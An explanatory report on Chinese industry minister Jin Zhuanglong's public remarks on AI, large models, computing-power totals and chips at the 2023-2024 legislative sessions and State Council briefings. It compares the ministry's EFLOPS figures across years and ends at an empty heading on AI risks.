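# Jin Zhuanglong's public remarks on artificial intelligence at China's annual legislative sessions and government briefings

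## Who was Jin Zhuanglong, and at what kind of press events did he speak?

Jin Zhuanglong, born in March 1964, is a Chinese aerospace engineer and former official who headed the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) from 2022 to 2025. MIIT oversees manufacturing, telecommunications, electronics and software, so it has a role in most of the Chinese industries that build or buy artificial intelligence. ChatGPT was released a few months after Jin took office, and Chinese companies soon raced to build their own "large models", the usual Chinese term for very large AI models trained on broad data.

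Jin's public statements on AI were few, short and full of official phrases. He made several to reporters, either during the annual session of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, or at central government press conferences at other times of the year. How much weight to give these statements depends on the office he held and how these events work.

### Career and removal

Jin earned a degree in winged missile design from Beihang University in Beijing in 1986 and a master's from the Shanghai Academy of Spaceflight Technology in 1989. He joined the Shanghai Aerospace Bureau as a technician and was running it by January 1998. He later held senior posts at the state space contractor and, from 2004, at the government commission for the defence industry. He also earned a doctorate in industrial economics during this period.

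In 2005 Jin became a deputy leader of the team preparing to develop a large Chinese passenger aircraft. When the state set up the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC) in 2008 to build it, he became general manager, and he was chairman from 2012 to 2017. He spent the next five years in the Communist Party office that coordinates civilian and military industry. None of these posts was in computing or software.

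A Chinese ministry has two top positions, party secretary and minister, and one person usually holds both. Jin was appointed to them five weeks apart. *Two ministries welcome new heads* (Luo, 2022) reports that he became party secretary on 29 July 2022, replacing Xiao Yaqing, whom the party's discipline commission was investigating. The business magazine Caixin described him as a top aerospace expert in *China Names New MIIT Head After Corruption Probe of Predecessor* (2022). The NPC's Standing Committee, which acts for the legislature between full sessions, approved his appointment as minister on 2 September 2022, according to *Top legislature concludes standing committee session* (2022) by the state news agency Xinhua. Lists that date his term as minister from July use the date of the party appointment.

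Jin left in the same two steps, when Li Lecheng replaced him as party secretary on 28 February 2025 and he ceased to be minister on 30 April. On 29 October 2026 the party's Central Committee approved a disciplinary report on his "serious violations of discipline and law" and confirmed an earlier Politburo decision to expel him from the party. The official communiqué, Xinhua's *受权发布丨中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), gives no details of the case. The telecoms news site C114 noted in *工信部原党组书记、部长金壮龙被开除党籍处分* (2026) that Jin had been a member of that Central Committee. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing Reuters and NBC News in *На пленуме ЦК КПК из партии исключили 33 высокопоставленных чиновника* (2026), listed him among 33 former senior officials expelled from the party, and NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026) gives the same total.

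### What the ministry controls in AI

MIIT handles the industrial side of AI. The ministry writes industrial policy, supervises product standards, regulates telecommunications and approves fixed-asset investment projects in industry and communications. It manages the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund with the Ministry of Finance, and the state invests in semiconductor companies through this fund. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the ministry, drafts much of the ministry's rules and standards.

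The ministry also oversees data centres, because Chinese regulation treats them as a telecommunications service. That is why Jin was the minister who announced a trial opening of internet data centres to foreign investors in March 2024, as reported in Xinhua's *China to further reform, opening up to advance new industrialization* (2024).

Other bodies handle the rest of AI policy. The Ministry of Science and Technology plans state research programmes. The National Development and Reform Commission draws up economy-wide plans and steers large infrastructure projects. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, polices online content and leads on the rules for public chatbots. These responsibilities overlap. MIIT has some cybersecurity powers, including supervision of databases of software vulnerabilities, and since 2023 mobile apps have needed its approval before app stores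 can offer them.

MIIT handles questions about how many factories use AI, while the internet regulator is mainly responsible for what a chatbot may tell its users. If Jin left content rules or basic research out of an answer, he may have been keeping to his own ministry's work.

### The Ministers' Corridor

Each March the NPC and the national political advisory body meet in Beijing at the same time. The Chinese press calls these meetings the Two Sessions, which *China to Further Invest in Manufacturing, MIIT Minister Says* (Zhu, 2023) describes as the country's annual policy-setting meetings. At the Ministers' Corridor, which some English reports call the Ministers' Passage, ministers stop to speak to reporters in the Great Hall of the People before or after some of the NPC's plenary meetings.

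Jin first appeared at the Corridor as minister on 5 March 2023, when three ministers met the press after the NPC's opening meeting, according to Fan (2023) in *Nation to take steps to steady industrial growth*. The local newspaper Qingdao Zaobao (2023) reported that Jin was asked how to keep industry growing, how to speed up the upgrading of traditional industries, and what new measures would help 5G. AI was not among the topics it listed. His answers were lists of tasks with a few headline figures. *China to see recovery of industrial economy this year*, Han and Liu's (2023) report for the party newspaper People's Daily, opened with the economic forecast.

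He returned to the Corridor on 8 March 2024, as pictured in *MIIT Minister* (2024), from the state broadcaster CGTN. He announced the data-centre trial and said China would remove all remaining restrictions on foreign investment in manufacturing. Judging by this appearance, the Corridor has room for a handful of announcements but little for discussing how a technology works or what might go wrong with it.

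### State Council briefings

The Information Office of the State Council, China's central government, holds press conferences at which a ministry's leaders make a statement and then take questions. Many belong to a themed series. Jin's briefing on 1 March 2023, four days before the NPC opened, was part of a series in which ministries set out their plans for the year. The briefing's stated subject was new industrialization and a stronger "real economy", according to China Daily's *R&D of 6G, other future tech to get high priority* (2023).

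The finance ministry appeared in the same series on the same day, and coverage of its briefing gives some idea of who asks the questions. Ouyang (2023), in *2023年将开展财会监督专项行动*, reported on it for the China Securities Journal, a financial daily, which noted above the headline that the ministry had answered a question from one of the newspaper's reporters. A vice minister replied, although the finance minister was also on the platform. Ministers share these events with their deputies, and any of them may answer.

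Jin gave his second briefing on 5 July 2024, in the series "Promoting high-quality development". Vice minister Xin Guobin and Zhao Zhiguo, the ministry's chief engineer and spokesman, sat with him. In *工信部：把高质量发展要求贯穿到新型工业化全过程*, Qi (2024) set out questions and answers for the trade newspaper China Electronics News, attributing the first question only to a "reporter" without naming the outlet.

That first exchange is typical of these press events. The reporter called industry the "ballast" of the national economy, noted that output growth had slowed in May, and asked for the ministry's view. Jin also called industry "ballast" and said it had made up 31.7% of GDP in 2023. He said output at larger industrial firms had risen 6.2% in the first five months of 2024, 1.6 percentage points faster than in 2023. He conceded that domestic demand was still too weak and conditions abroad were difficult,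 then turned to the ministry's plans for ten key industries, from steel to electronics, which together account for about 70% of larger firms' output.

Jin had used the same "ballast" image in the Corridor sixteen months earlier. His comparison implies growth of 4.6% for 2023, the same figure Xin had announced at a State Council briefing in January 2024, as printed in China Electronics News' *工信部解读2023年工业和信息化热点* (2024).

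It is harder to establish how far officials and reporters settle questions beforehand. Jin quoted figures to the decimal point and had lists of programmes ready, which shows that he came prepared. But any industry minister expects a question about industrial growth, so his preparation alone does not prove that anyone submitted the question in advance. A reporter who uses one of the ministry's regular metaphors may have agreed the wording with officials or only read their earlier statements.

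Jin's remarks at these events are much better evidence of ministry policy than of his private opinions. He spoke for the ministry, alongside colleagues who could have read out the same figures. A new phrase or target in his answers probably reflects a change in a plan or official document rather than in his own views.

### Where the phrases come from

The Government Work Report, which the premier delivers to the NPC each March, shapes the language of these events more than any other document. It sets the government's priorities for the year, and ministries then use its phrases. Jin spoke at the 2023 Corridor right after the meeting at which the premier delivered the report, and at the 2024 Corridor three days after that year's report. "AI Plus", the name for the policy of applying AI across the whole economy, first appeared in the report in March 2024, so nothing about Jin's views can be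 inferred from its absence in his 2023 remarks.

Jin also answered questions based on Party documents. In October 2024, Zhang interviewed him for China Electronics News, a newspaper that MIIT supervises (*加快推进新型工业化*, Zhang, 2024). Zhang quoted a phrase about keeping manufacturing at a "reasonable share" of the economy, from a decision the Central Committee had adopted that summer, and asked what the ministry would do to achieve this. Jin repeated the phrase and listed the ministry's related work.

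A few other terms recur throughout his remarks:

- **New industrialization** is the official programme for upgrading Chinese industry through technology. Jin placed AI under this heading, as one of the means of modernising factories and supply chains.
- **Emerging industries** are sectors that are already growing, and **future industries** are sectors still at an early stage. At the March 2023 briefing Jin promised an action plan for future industries. The cutting-edge technologies that China Daily listed in its report included 6G, humanoid robots, the metaverse and quantum technology.
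- **Computing power** means the calculating capacity of data centres. Officials count it in EFLOPS, and one EFLOPS is 10^18 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) a second.

### The appearances

Jin spoke at these four press events between his appointment and his removal.

| Date | Event | Setting | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | State Council briefing | Series on ministries' plans for the year; subject: new industrialization | China Daily |
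| 5 March 2023 | Ministers' Corridor | After the NPC's opening meeting; one of three ministers | Fan; Qingdao Zaobao |
| 8 March 2024 | Ministers' Corridor | During the NPC's 2024 session | CGTN; Xinhua |
| 5 July 2024 | State Council briefing | Series on high-quality development; with Xin Guobin and Zhao Zhiguo | Qi |

Xin led the ministry's January 2024 briefing, joined by Zhao and a second spokesperson, Tao Qing. Jin was not on the panel, so statements from that day are the ministry's rather than his. He no longer headed the ministry when the NPC met in March 2025, having already lost the post of party secretary.

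Jin had more room in speeches and interviews to develop some of the points he made briefly to reporters. In a December 2023 speech reported on the Chinese government's website, gov.cn, he named "new industrialization enabled by artificial intelligence" among the ministry's priorities. A long interview from January 2024, *构建以先进制造业为骨干的现代化产业体系*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has translated, contains his fullest inventory of Chinese industry, down to its 666 official sub-categories. He also repeated his set phrases there. In the Corridor in March 2023, he said China had led the world in manufacturing for 13 years running, and in the interview he said 14.

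He was still at work on 25 December 2024, when he chaired a meeting with the heads of 20 technology companies in fields including quantum technology, humanoid robots and software, according to China Electronics News' *工业和信息化部召开第十二次制造业企业座谈会* (2024).

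## How did his remarks on AI and large models change between 2023 and 2024?

In March 2023 Jin listed AI among several growing industries when speaking to reporters. In January 2024 he described it as one of the ministry's four main tasks in modernising Chinese industry, and that July he answered a reporter's question about it. Throughout, he spoke of AI mainly as something for factories to use. He said very little about large models. His clearest statement on them is one sentence in an interview, which is missing from the published English translation.

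### March 2023: AI as one industry among many

Jin mentioned AI at the State Council briefing of 1 March 2023, although 6G took the headline. China Daily quoted him promising measures to cultivate "strategic emerging industries, such as artificial intelligence", followed by biological manufacturing, connected vehicles, the internet of things and low-carbon development. "Strategic emerging industries" is the full official name for the emerging category. The newspaper reports no further remarks from him on AI. CGTN's *China accelerates new industrialization to bolster real economy* (2023) covers his remarks on manufacturing and supply chains at the same briefing but does not mention AI.

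His list of future industries that day did not include AI. He encouraged local governments to run trials in the fields he listed. The action plan he had promised seems to be MIIT's *Implementation Opinions of Seven Ministries* (2024), which came out almost eleven months later, on 29 January 2024. According to China Daily's *Firms to get support for future tech, products* (2024), it named six broad directions: manufacturing, information, materials, energy, space and health. It also called for breakthroughs in about 100 core technologies, and for a first batch of incubators and pilot zones by 2025.

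At the Ministers' Corridor on 5 March 2023, Jin talked about industry and 5G. Four summaries of his answers (Fan; Han and Liu; CGTN; Qingdao Zaobao) do not mention AI. The closest remark, reported by Han and Liu, was about a plan to build intelligent factories and supply chains in key industries. Because these are not transcripts, all four may have left out a passing remark about AI. He probably said nothing substantial about it, since ChatGPT was a major story in China at the time and reporters had good reason to use a minister's comment on it.

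Wang Zhigang, the science minister, said at the same session that ChatGPT had attracted attention because it was a large model that combined huge amounts of data, great computing power and good algorithms, according to CCTV+'s *China to expand AI application scenarios to serve social, economic development* (2023). He thought the hard part was producing good answers in real time. A slower system could also understand ordinary language and hold a conversation.

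Wang admitted that China was behind. He said its researchers had worked in the field for many years, but "it may still take some time to reach the level of OpenAI", the American company that makes ChatGPT. According to Qingdao Zaobao, he said that many companies can build an engine but the engines differ in quality, and that every footballer dribbles and shoots but it is not easy to do it as well as Lionel Messi.

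He also said that China must pay attention to the ethics of science and technology. Xinhua's *China to better use AI to serve socio-economic development* (2023) covers this point only in its closing sentence. The rest of his answer was about putting AI to use. His ministry had started demonstration projects, such as smart docks, so that users' needs as well as research would drive the technology.

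Coverage of Jin's own press events includes no comparable explanation of how a large model works or how far China trailed. The two ministries' responsibilities probably explain much of this difference. Wang's ministry was responsible for state research programmes, so he was the obvious person to ask about a new research product from abroad. Jin's answers that day are weak evidence that he or his ministry had no interest in AI.

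### Late 2023: AI as a tool for the rest of industry

The ministry was already doing more on AI by August 2023, when it invited companies and research teams to compete for a set of future-industry projects in four priority fields, including general-purpose AI (China Electronics News, 2024). After a national conference on new industrialization on 22 and 23 September, Jin said it had given the ministry's work "strong confidence and strength".

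His own remarks on AI became more specific in an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, published on 4 November 2023. He called for more research in future industries such as AI, and said it could support a new wave of industrialisation, with possible uses in industry, manufacturing and medicine. Chik reported the interview in *The future is AI and humanoid robots, China's industry minister says*, for the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post, and discussed it in the context of China's technological rivalry with the United States, which Jin does not mention in the quoted remarks.

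The interview also covered local pilot projects, but the English reports differ on the ministry's role. Ma (2023), in *China to accelerate AI research and support local governments in pilot applications*, wrote that the ministry would introduce industrial policies to help local governments test AI. Chik wrote that the ministry supports local governments in running pilots and making their own industrial policies. Both reports indicate that Jin wanted local trials, but it is less clear who would write the policies.

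At a symposium on 27 December, Jin spoke of AI enabling new industrialization, a phrase he would repeat through 2024. Xinhua's *China in full swing to promote new industrialization* (2023) listed this last, after innovation, the upgrading of traditional industries, green development and emerging industries.

On 1 March 2023, Jin presented AI as an industry for the ministry to cultivate, much like biological manufacturing. By the end of the year, he was using the formula to present AI as a way to improve other industries as well. The ministry oversees industries from steel to electronics, so this made AI relevant to nearly all of its work.

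### The January 2024 interview

Jin explained the idea at more length in the interview that People's Daily published in January 2024. The interviewer asked how the ministry would carry out the main tasks in building a modern industrial system, and Jin named four:

1. Upgrade traditional industries.
2. Protect China's lead in industries where it is already strong, such as shipbuilding and solar power.
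3. Cultivate emerging and future industries.
4. Use AI to advance new industrialization.

The first three tasks each concern a group of industries, while the fourth applies to all of them. Jin called AI "a strategic technology" and said it was already proving useful in product design and production. He wanted to strengthen its technical base of computing power, algorithms, models and data.

But much of what he put under this heading was ordinary digitalisation. He talked about building factories that run on 5G, improving industrial networks and helping small firms that did not want to go digital, did not dare to or did not know how. He returned to the small firms at the July 2024 briefing, Qi reported, and promised them small, light, precise and quick-to-install digital products to bring down the cost. His remarks often don't make clear where digitalisation stops and AI begins. A factory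 that installs sensors and planning software would count towards most of these goals without using anything like a chatbot.

Jin also mentioned AI in the third task. Unlike in March 2023, he listed it with the future industries, alongside humanoid robots, the metaverse and 6G, rather than among his examples of emerging industries.

### AI Plus reaches the Ministers' Corridor

The Government Work Report of 5 March 2024 introduced the "AI Plus" initiative in a single sentence, which also called for more research on big data and AI, wider use of both, and digital industry clusters that could compete internationally. Several reports since 2017 had already mentioned AI, with promises to speed up AI research and its conversion into products, or to strengthen the development and application of "new-generation" AI.

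Later that month, China Electronics News explained that the "plus" in AI Plus meant combining AI with a particular sector. In manufacturing, AI would help improve quality and cut costs at every stage of production. In medicine, it would help manage patients and analyse their data. The newspaper gave similar examples for education and transport. It reported that in 2023, 15% of Chinese companies used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, which left plenty of room for growth. At this stage, AI Plus was a general direction with a few examples, and the detailed documents came later.

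The industrial part of the policy predated its name. On 22 January 2024, Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting on bringing AI into new industrialization. Xinhua's *Steps unveiled to boost smart manufacturing* (2024) reported measures to speed up the "smart transformation" of key industries and develop intelligent products.

Jin came to the Corridor on 8 March with a new slogan to connect to his ministry's existing work. According to Xinhua, the questions were about the state of Chinese industry and how the government would help small and medium-sized firms specialise, and none was about AI.

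Jin answered the first with a long list of achievements and tasks. China Electronics News printed the fullest version. He mentioned AI under the last of the main tasks, the "deep integration" of information technology and industry. This task had two parts: building communications infrastructure, including 5G and computing power, and making manufacturing more digital, connected and intelligent. Under the second part, he said the ministry would guide different kinds of manufacturers through digital transformation, launch the AI Plus initiative and "promote AI to empower new industrialization". He then moved on to foreign investment.

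That was all he said about AI in the printed text, roughly half a sentence. The first half repeated the Government Work Report's wording, and the second half was the phrase he and his ministry had been using since the previous year. He gave no example of a factory using AI, no target and no budget. The remark does show that, three days after the premier announced AI Plus, MIIT saw manufacturing as its share of the policy.

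Reports of this appearance differed in how much attention they gave to AI. Cheng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Wide range of issues raised in media interviews*, put AI in the heading of their item on Jin and opened with AI Plus and 6G. Xinhua's Chinese summary of the same answers is longer but does not mention AI. CGTN covered only his account of industry's achievements. Someone who read only the item by Cheng and colleagues might reasonably conclude that Jin had gone to the Corridor to talk about AI.

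Others at the 2024 session also treated AI as a way to solve manufacturing problems. Qian Feng, an engineer and member of the national political advisory body, told China Electronics News that people put too much weight on the words "artificial intelligence". Qian said AI was only a tool, and the important thing was to understand manufacturers' needs and weaknesses. Jin's position was similar, but he never put it as sharply in his public remarks.

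### July 2024: a direct question about AI

Jin gave his most direct answer on the subject at the State Council briefing on 5 July 2024. A reporter said that "emerging industries such as AI" and "future industries such as humanoid robots" were attracting a lot of attention, and asked what the ministry would do to develop them.

Jin began with AI in general. In the text that Qi edited, he said AI has given the economy new momentum and is "profoundly changing the way people work and live". He said other countries were making plans for AI and robotics, and that China was "actively exploring" too. He wanted companies to move early and keep investing.

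He now listed AI among the emerging industries again, alongside new materials, connected electric vehicles, energy storage, hydrogen, biological manufacturing, commercial spaceflight and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and other low-flying aircraft. Emerging industries as a whole made up about 13% of GDP. To help the listed industries grow, the ministry would use China's large home market and its many settings for trying out new products. It hoped to produce leading companies that would draw suppliers and customers around them, and eventually new "pillar" industries.

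The rest of Jin's answer was about future industries. According to China Daily, he named 6G and a next-generation internet, quantum technology, humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces, the metaverse, atomic-scale manufacturing, and deep-sea and space technology. He promised research projects, "landmark products" and incubators for these industries. So the ministry expected the market to drive much of AI's development, while humanoid robots still needed basic technical progress.

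AI moved from the emerging list in March 2023 to the future list that winter, and was back on the emerging list by July 2024. Jin did not explain the change, and it may not mean much. The reporter's question had already sorted AI and humanoid robots into categories, and Jin followed the same order. Officials may also have meant different kinds of AI at different times. General-purpose AI, the subject of the August 2023 competition, was still at an early stage, while companies had been selling products such as image recognition for years. Jin's July remarks do fit the AI Plus policy, which emphasizes using the technology widely.

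His deputy Xin Guobin spoke more practically about AI in factories that day. Asked about replacing old equipment, Xin said the ministry would move faster to combine AI, big data, cloud computing and 5G with traditional industries, and would promote industrial robots and smart logistics. In a separate answer, he said China had 421 national demonstration factories for smart manufacturing, and that those making products such as large aircraft and high-speed trains had cut development times by about 30%.

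Yan Jianwen, the chairman of an equipment manufacturer and a member of the political advisory body, had told China Electronics News in March that more than 90% of these 421 factories used AI. These figures do not show how much AI contributed to the savings. The factories had also installed other digital systems, and they were probably already better run than most, since the government had picked them as models.

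### One sentence on large models

The record of his press events does not show Jin, China's industry minister, speaking at length about large models in 2023 or 2024, though Chinese companies were releasing them in large numbers. Neither the reports of his two appearances in March 2023 nor the fullest text of his Corridor answers in March 2024 shows him using the term. In July 2024 he did not use it in the part of his answer about AI, and China Daily's account of the rest does not mention it either.

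In the Chinese text of the January 2024 interview, Jin said that one focus of large-model technology is its use in production, and that China should plan for both general-purpose large models and specialised models for particular fields. A specialised model might be built for steelmaking or for designing machine parts. Three principles would guide the work: closer integration of AI and manufacturing, priority for smart manufacturing, and a focus on practical applications. He also wanted the government to encourage both the companies that supply models and those that might buy them.

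The translation by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Constructing a Modern Industrial System Centered on Advanced Manufacturing* (2024), omits this passage, although the Chinese text printed alongside includes it. The English goes straight from the difficulties of small firms to the next sentence, on intelligent manufacturing. Anyone reading only the English would conclude that Jin had not mentioned large models in the interview.

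Jin's interview was online by 10 January. The three principles reappeared in Xinhua's account of the State Council meeting of 22 January, which stressed the integration of AI and manufacturing, intelligent manufacturing and practical applications. Officials had probably drafted the policy before Jin spoke, so his sentence is best read as a preview of it.

Most of the remarks about large models around the 2024 session came from people other than Jin. Yu Xiaohui, the head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told China Electronics News that China had more than 100 large models and that the leading companies' services had passed 100 million users. Yu's figures could easily be mistaken for Jin's because the academy is a think tank belonging to Jin's ministry. Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of the AI company iFlytek and a deputy to the NPC, called for a national plan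 for general-purpose AI.

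## What did he say about chips and computing power?

Jin spoke readily about computing power and once gave a national total for it. He said much less about chips. He named integrated circuits, the general term for chips, as an industry to improve and finance, and he admitted that China had weaknesses in "core technologies". He never mentioned AI chips or the American restrictions on selling them to China in his reported remarks. Newspapers connected his remarks to both, and his deputies named particular kinds of chip more readily than he did.

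### Why large models need both

Training a large model means adjusting billions of numerical settings, called parameters, as it processes huge amounts of text. Ordinary processors (CPUs) are slow at this. Graphics processors (GPUs) and other AI chips do many of the calculations at once, and developers link thousands of them to work as a single machine.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the ministry's think tank, gave rough estimates of the computing power AI models need in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025 年)* (2025). Training a general-purpose model from scratch takes a cluster of about ten thousand high-end chips, with a capacity measured in EFLOPS. A centre with a few tenths of an EFLOPS is enough to train a model with around ten billion parameters or fewer, or to run a finished one. A country with a large total capacity can therefore still struggle to train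 leading models if that capacity is spread across many small centres or its chips are the wrong kind.

In October 2022, about a month after Jin became minister, the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The American chip designer Nvidia then offered Chinese customers less powerful versions, and in October 2023 the US government widened the rules to cover those too. Chinese companies could still build data centres, but they had more trouble getting the best chips for them. Foreign reporters therefore tended to interpret Jin's statements about technology as comments on the restrictions.

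### The 197 EFLOPS figure

Jin called computing power "a key productivity in the digital economy era" in a speech opening a computing conference in the north-western city of Yinchuan on 19 August 2023. According to China Daily (2023), he said China's total computing power had reached 197 EFLOPS by the end of 2022, second only to the United States. By the ministry's rule of thumb, one EFLOPS is roughly the computing power of two million ordinary laptops, so 197 EFLOPS would match nearly 400 million.

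The date is probably wrong. The ministry had already published a total of 180 EFLOPS for the end of 2022, as reported in Xinhua's *China makes solid progress in developing computing power* (2023), and CAICT used the same figure in a white paper that September. Two Chinese reports of the conference, by People's Daily's overseas edition and the state broadcaster CCTV, gave 197 EFLOPS as the total "as of now". Most likely, therefore, the 197 EFLOPS figure describes mid-2023 and China Daily's reporter or translator misdated it.

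Jin also told the conference that he wanted to create clusters of data centres, help eastern and western China share capacity, and increase the supply of high-performance computing for AI, according to CCTV. China Daily added its own explanation that Chinese companies were launching chatbots like ChatGPT and would need more computing power to train them. In the remarks it quoted, Jin talked about manufacturing and the digital transformation of society.

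### Building "moderately" ahead of demand

At the Ministers' Corridor on 8 March 2024, Jin promised that China would "moderately advance" the construction of 5G networks, computing power and other information infrastructure (Asia News Network, 2024). The phrase almost certainly translates *shidu chaoqian* (适度超前), which means building somewhat ahead of present demand, although the English sounds like a promise to build at a moderate pace.

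The idea is that networks and data centres take a long time to build, and companies will not develop services that depend on them until they exist. The state therefore builds them before there is demand for them. The word "moderately" is a warning against building too much.

Jin was repeating an official phrase here too. The premier's Government Work Report that year called for building digital infrastructure moderately ahead of demand and for a single national computing system, as CAICT (2024) noted in a white paper on cloud computing. Jin had already used the phrase in *Fully Implement the Spirit of the 20th Party Congress to Vigorously Advance New Industrialization* (2024), a long article that the ministry published on 28 February, a week before the premier's report. He wrote there that China should "continue" to stay moderately ahead in 5G and computing, so his Corridor promise confirmed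 an existing policy.

In the same article, Jin drew his clearest link between computing power and large models, and said more about the models than he had in his January interview. He again called for a stronger technical base to improve the models' performance. He listed digital infrastructure among China's advantages in developing them, along with its data, its home market and manufacturers' demand for the technology. He expected "very fierce international competition" over the use of large models in production. He did not discuss which chips the models would run on.

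The word "moderately" was justified. In October 2023 the ministry and five other bodies had called for closer checks on new data-centre projects in areas where less than half the existing rack space was in use. Two years later CAICT still found large differences in how heavily operators used AI computing centres, and it said those led by local governments and state investment companies in particular needed to become more useful. Jin did not mention idle capacity in his reported Corridor remarks.

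### From 197 to 230 EFLOPS

The next national total in the coverage of Jin's press events was 230 EFLOPS, at the State Council briefing of 5 July 2024. Jin led the briefing, but in the transcript that Qi edited, Zhao Zhiguo, the chief engineer, gave the figure in reply to a question about the communications industry. Zhao said the total was among the highest in the world and gave no date for it.

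The increase from 197 to 230 is about 17%. Jin and Zhao spoke almost eleven months apart, but Zhao's figure was already half a year old. Yang (2024) reports in *运营商启动新一轮集采 AI服务器需求旺盛* that vice minister Shan Zhongde had given the same total at an earlier State Council briefing and dated it to the end of 2023. If Jin's figure was for mid-2023, China added the 17% in about six months.

Comparing the two year-end totals gives a better yearly growth rate. Computing power rose about 28%, from 180 EFLOPS at the end of 2022 to 230 at the end of 2023, close to the "nearly 30 percent" a year that Xinhua had reported for the industry's recent growth. Using China Daily's date for the 197 figure would lower the growth for 2023 to 17%, a sharp slowdown that no official mentioned.

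### The October 2023 plan

The six government bodies set targets for this growth in MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), dated 8 October. They wanted the national total to pass 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with AI computing making up 35% of it. Xinhua's *China unveils action plan for computing power infrastructure development* (2023) gave the same total. An appendix to the plan broke the targets down by year:

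| Target | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power (EFLOPS) | 220 | 260 | 300 |
| Share that is AI computing | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| AI computing centres | 30 | 40 | 50 |

The plan's total computing power combines general-purpose computing, supercomputing and "intelligent" computing, the official Chinese term for computing designed for AI. Supercomputers mostly serve science and engineering.

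These targets were cautious. China finished 2023 at 230 EFLOPS, ten above that year's goal. Shan put AI computing at 70 EFLOPS of that total, or about 30%, which was the share planned for 2024. To reach 300 EFLOPS by the end of 2025, the total had to grow by about 30% in two years, barely more than it had grown in 2023 alone. Yang calculated that AI computing had to reach 105 EFLOPS by then. That was a 50% rise over two years, compared with growth of more than 70% in 2023.

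State-owned companies did some of the buying. Yang reported that China Mobile, one of the telecoms operators that the ministry regulates, was ordering nearly 8,000 AI servers, the industry's largest single purchase up to that point. Peng Zhen, chairman of the server maker Inspur, was franker about the problems than Jin was in his remarks on computing power. Peng told a company conference that AI systems still faced inefficient algorithms, too little computing power, slow connections between machines and limits on energy use.

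### Why the 2026 figures look so much bigger

The ministry's recent figures seem to be far higher than any Jin and his colleagues announced. Vice minister Zhang Yunming said in April 2026 that China had 1,882 EFLOPS of AI computing power at the end of March, China Electronics News reported. Ministry spokesperson Xie Cun said at a July briefing that the total had reached 2,185 EFLOPS by the end of June, up 177% in a year (China Electronics News, 2026).

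The 230 figure for the end of 2023 covers all computing, while the 2,185 figure covers only AI computing, so the more than ninefold difference between them is a poor measure of how much capacity has grown.

The other difference is in how officials count an operation. The ministry marked the March 2026 figure "FP16", meaning calculations on numbers stored in 16 bits. Scientific work often needs 32 or 64 bits for accuracy, but much AI computation needs only 16, and AI chips handle these shorter numbers far faster. Nvidia rates its A100 chip at 19.5 trillion operations a second in standard 32-bit arithmetic and 312 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic on its specialised circuits. The same chip can therefore add sixteen times as much to a national total if officials count 16-bit operations instead of 32-bit ones. The October 2023 plan did not specify a precision, so there is no reliable way to convert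 the older totals.

The ministry appears to have changed how it measures AI computing power. In August 2025 vice minister Xiong Jijun put it at 788 EFLOPS as of the end of June, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). That would be an elevenfold increase on Shan's 70 EFLOPS in eighteen months. But in May 2025 the National Data Administration was aiming for a national total of just over 300 EFLOPS by the end of the year, as People's Daily reported. That total should include AI computing. The ministry's figure for AI alone was more than twice as large, so the two agencies were almost certainly counting in different ways.

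The research firm IDC also estimated that China's AI computing power grew, rising 74% to 725 EFLOPS in 2024, according to People's Daily. That implies about 417 EFLOPS in 2023, roughly six times the ministry's figure for the end of that year.

| Date of figure | EFLOPS | What it covers | Official who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 180 | All computing | Ministry, unnamed |
| Probably mid-2023 | 197 | All computing | Jin |
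| End of 2023 | 230 | All computing | Shan; later Zhao |
| End of 2023 | 70 | AI computing | Shan |
| June 2025 | 788 | AI computing | Xiong |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | AI computing, 16-bit | Zhang |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | AI computing | Xie |

The last three figures do seem to belong together, since going from 788 to 2,185 is a rise of 177%, as Xie announced. AI computing in China has grown very fast since Jin left office, but his 197 EFLOPS is not a usable starting point for measuring that growth.

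### Chips and "outstanding shortcomings"

Jin's best-known remark bearing on chips came at the July 2024 briefing. He said Chinese industry had made great progress but was still "climbing over hurdles" on the way from being big to being strong, and that there were "outstanding shortcomings in key core technologies and basic industrial capabilities" (South China Morning Post, *China seeks to hop tech hurdles with robots, 6G as industrial development*, 2024). "Core technologies" is a broad official term that includes advanced chips but also covers areas such as industrial software and specialised materials, and Jin did not say which he meant.

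He had been using versions of this passage for months, but he varied what followed the image of climbing. In the January interview, as translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he went straight on to the favourable conditions for growth. In the February article he listed the shortcomings and added that the United States had "constantly constrained and suppressed" China's advanced manufacturing. In July he listed the shortcomings in nearly the same words, but the reported remarks refer only to a "complex and severe" external environment. The February sentence is the closest he came to mentioning export controls, but in it he complained of American pressure on manufacturing in general.

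The South China Morning Post was more specific, writing above its story that the ministry planned to make breakthroughs in emerging industries and "bypass restrictions". Jin does not mention restrictions in any of the remarks it quoted. This was the newspaper's interpretation, and a reasonable one given the American rules.

Jin referred to chips directly that day in his answer on industrial growth. He said the ministry would continue to use three state funds: one for integrated circuits, one for manufacturing upgrades and one for small firms. The funds were meant to draw other investors' money into important fields and "weak links", and so help China take a leading position in future technology. He gave no amount for the chip fund and named no company or type of chip. In the February article, he had also called for raising the level of integrated circuits, along with electronic components,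 software and communications equipment.

His deputies were more specific. At the August 2023 conference, Jin called for more research spending on computing, networks and storage, while Zhang Yunming spoke of developing CPUs, GPUs and servers. The October 2023 plan also named CPUs and GPUs, and called for computing centres to use "secure and trustworthy" hardware and for supply chains that China could control. Two years later, Xiong listed GPU chips among the core technologies in which China needed a breakthrough. Officials could therefore name AI chips in public. Jin generally spoke about whole industries and left the components to others, so the fact that he didn't mention GPUs is weak evidence of how much they mattered to the ministry.

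## Did he speak about the risks of AI, and what did the ministry say after he left?

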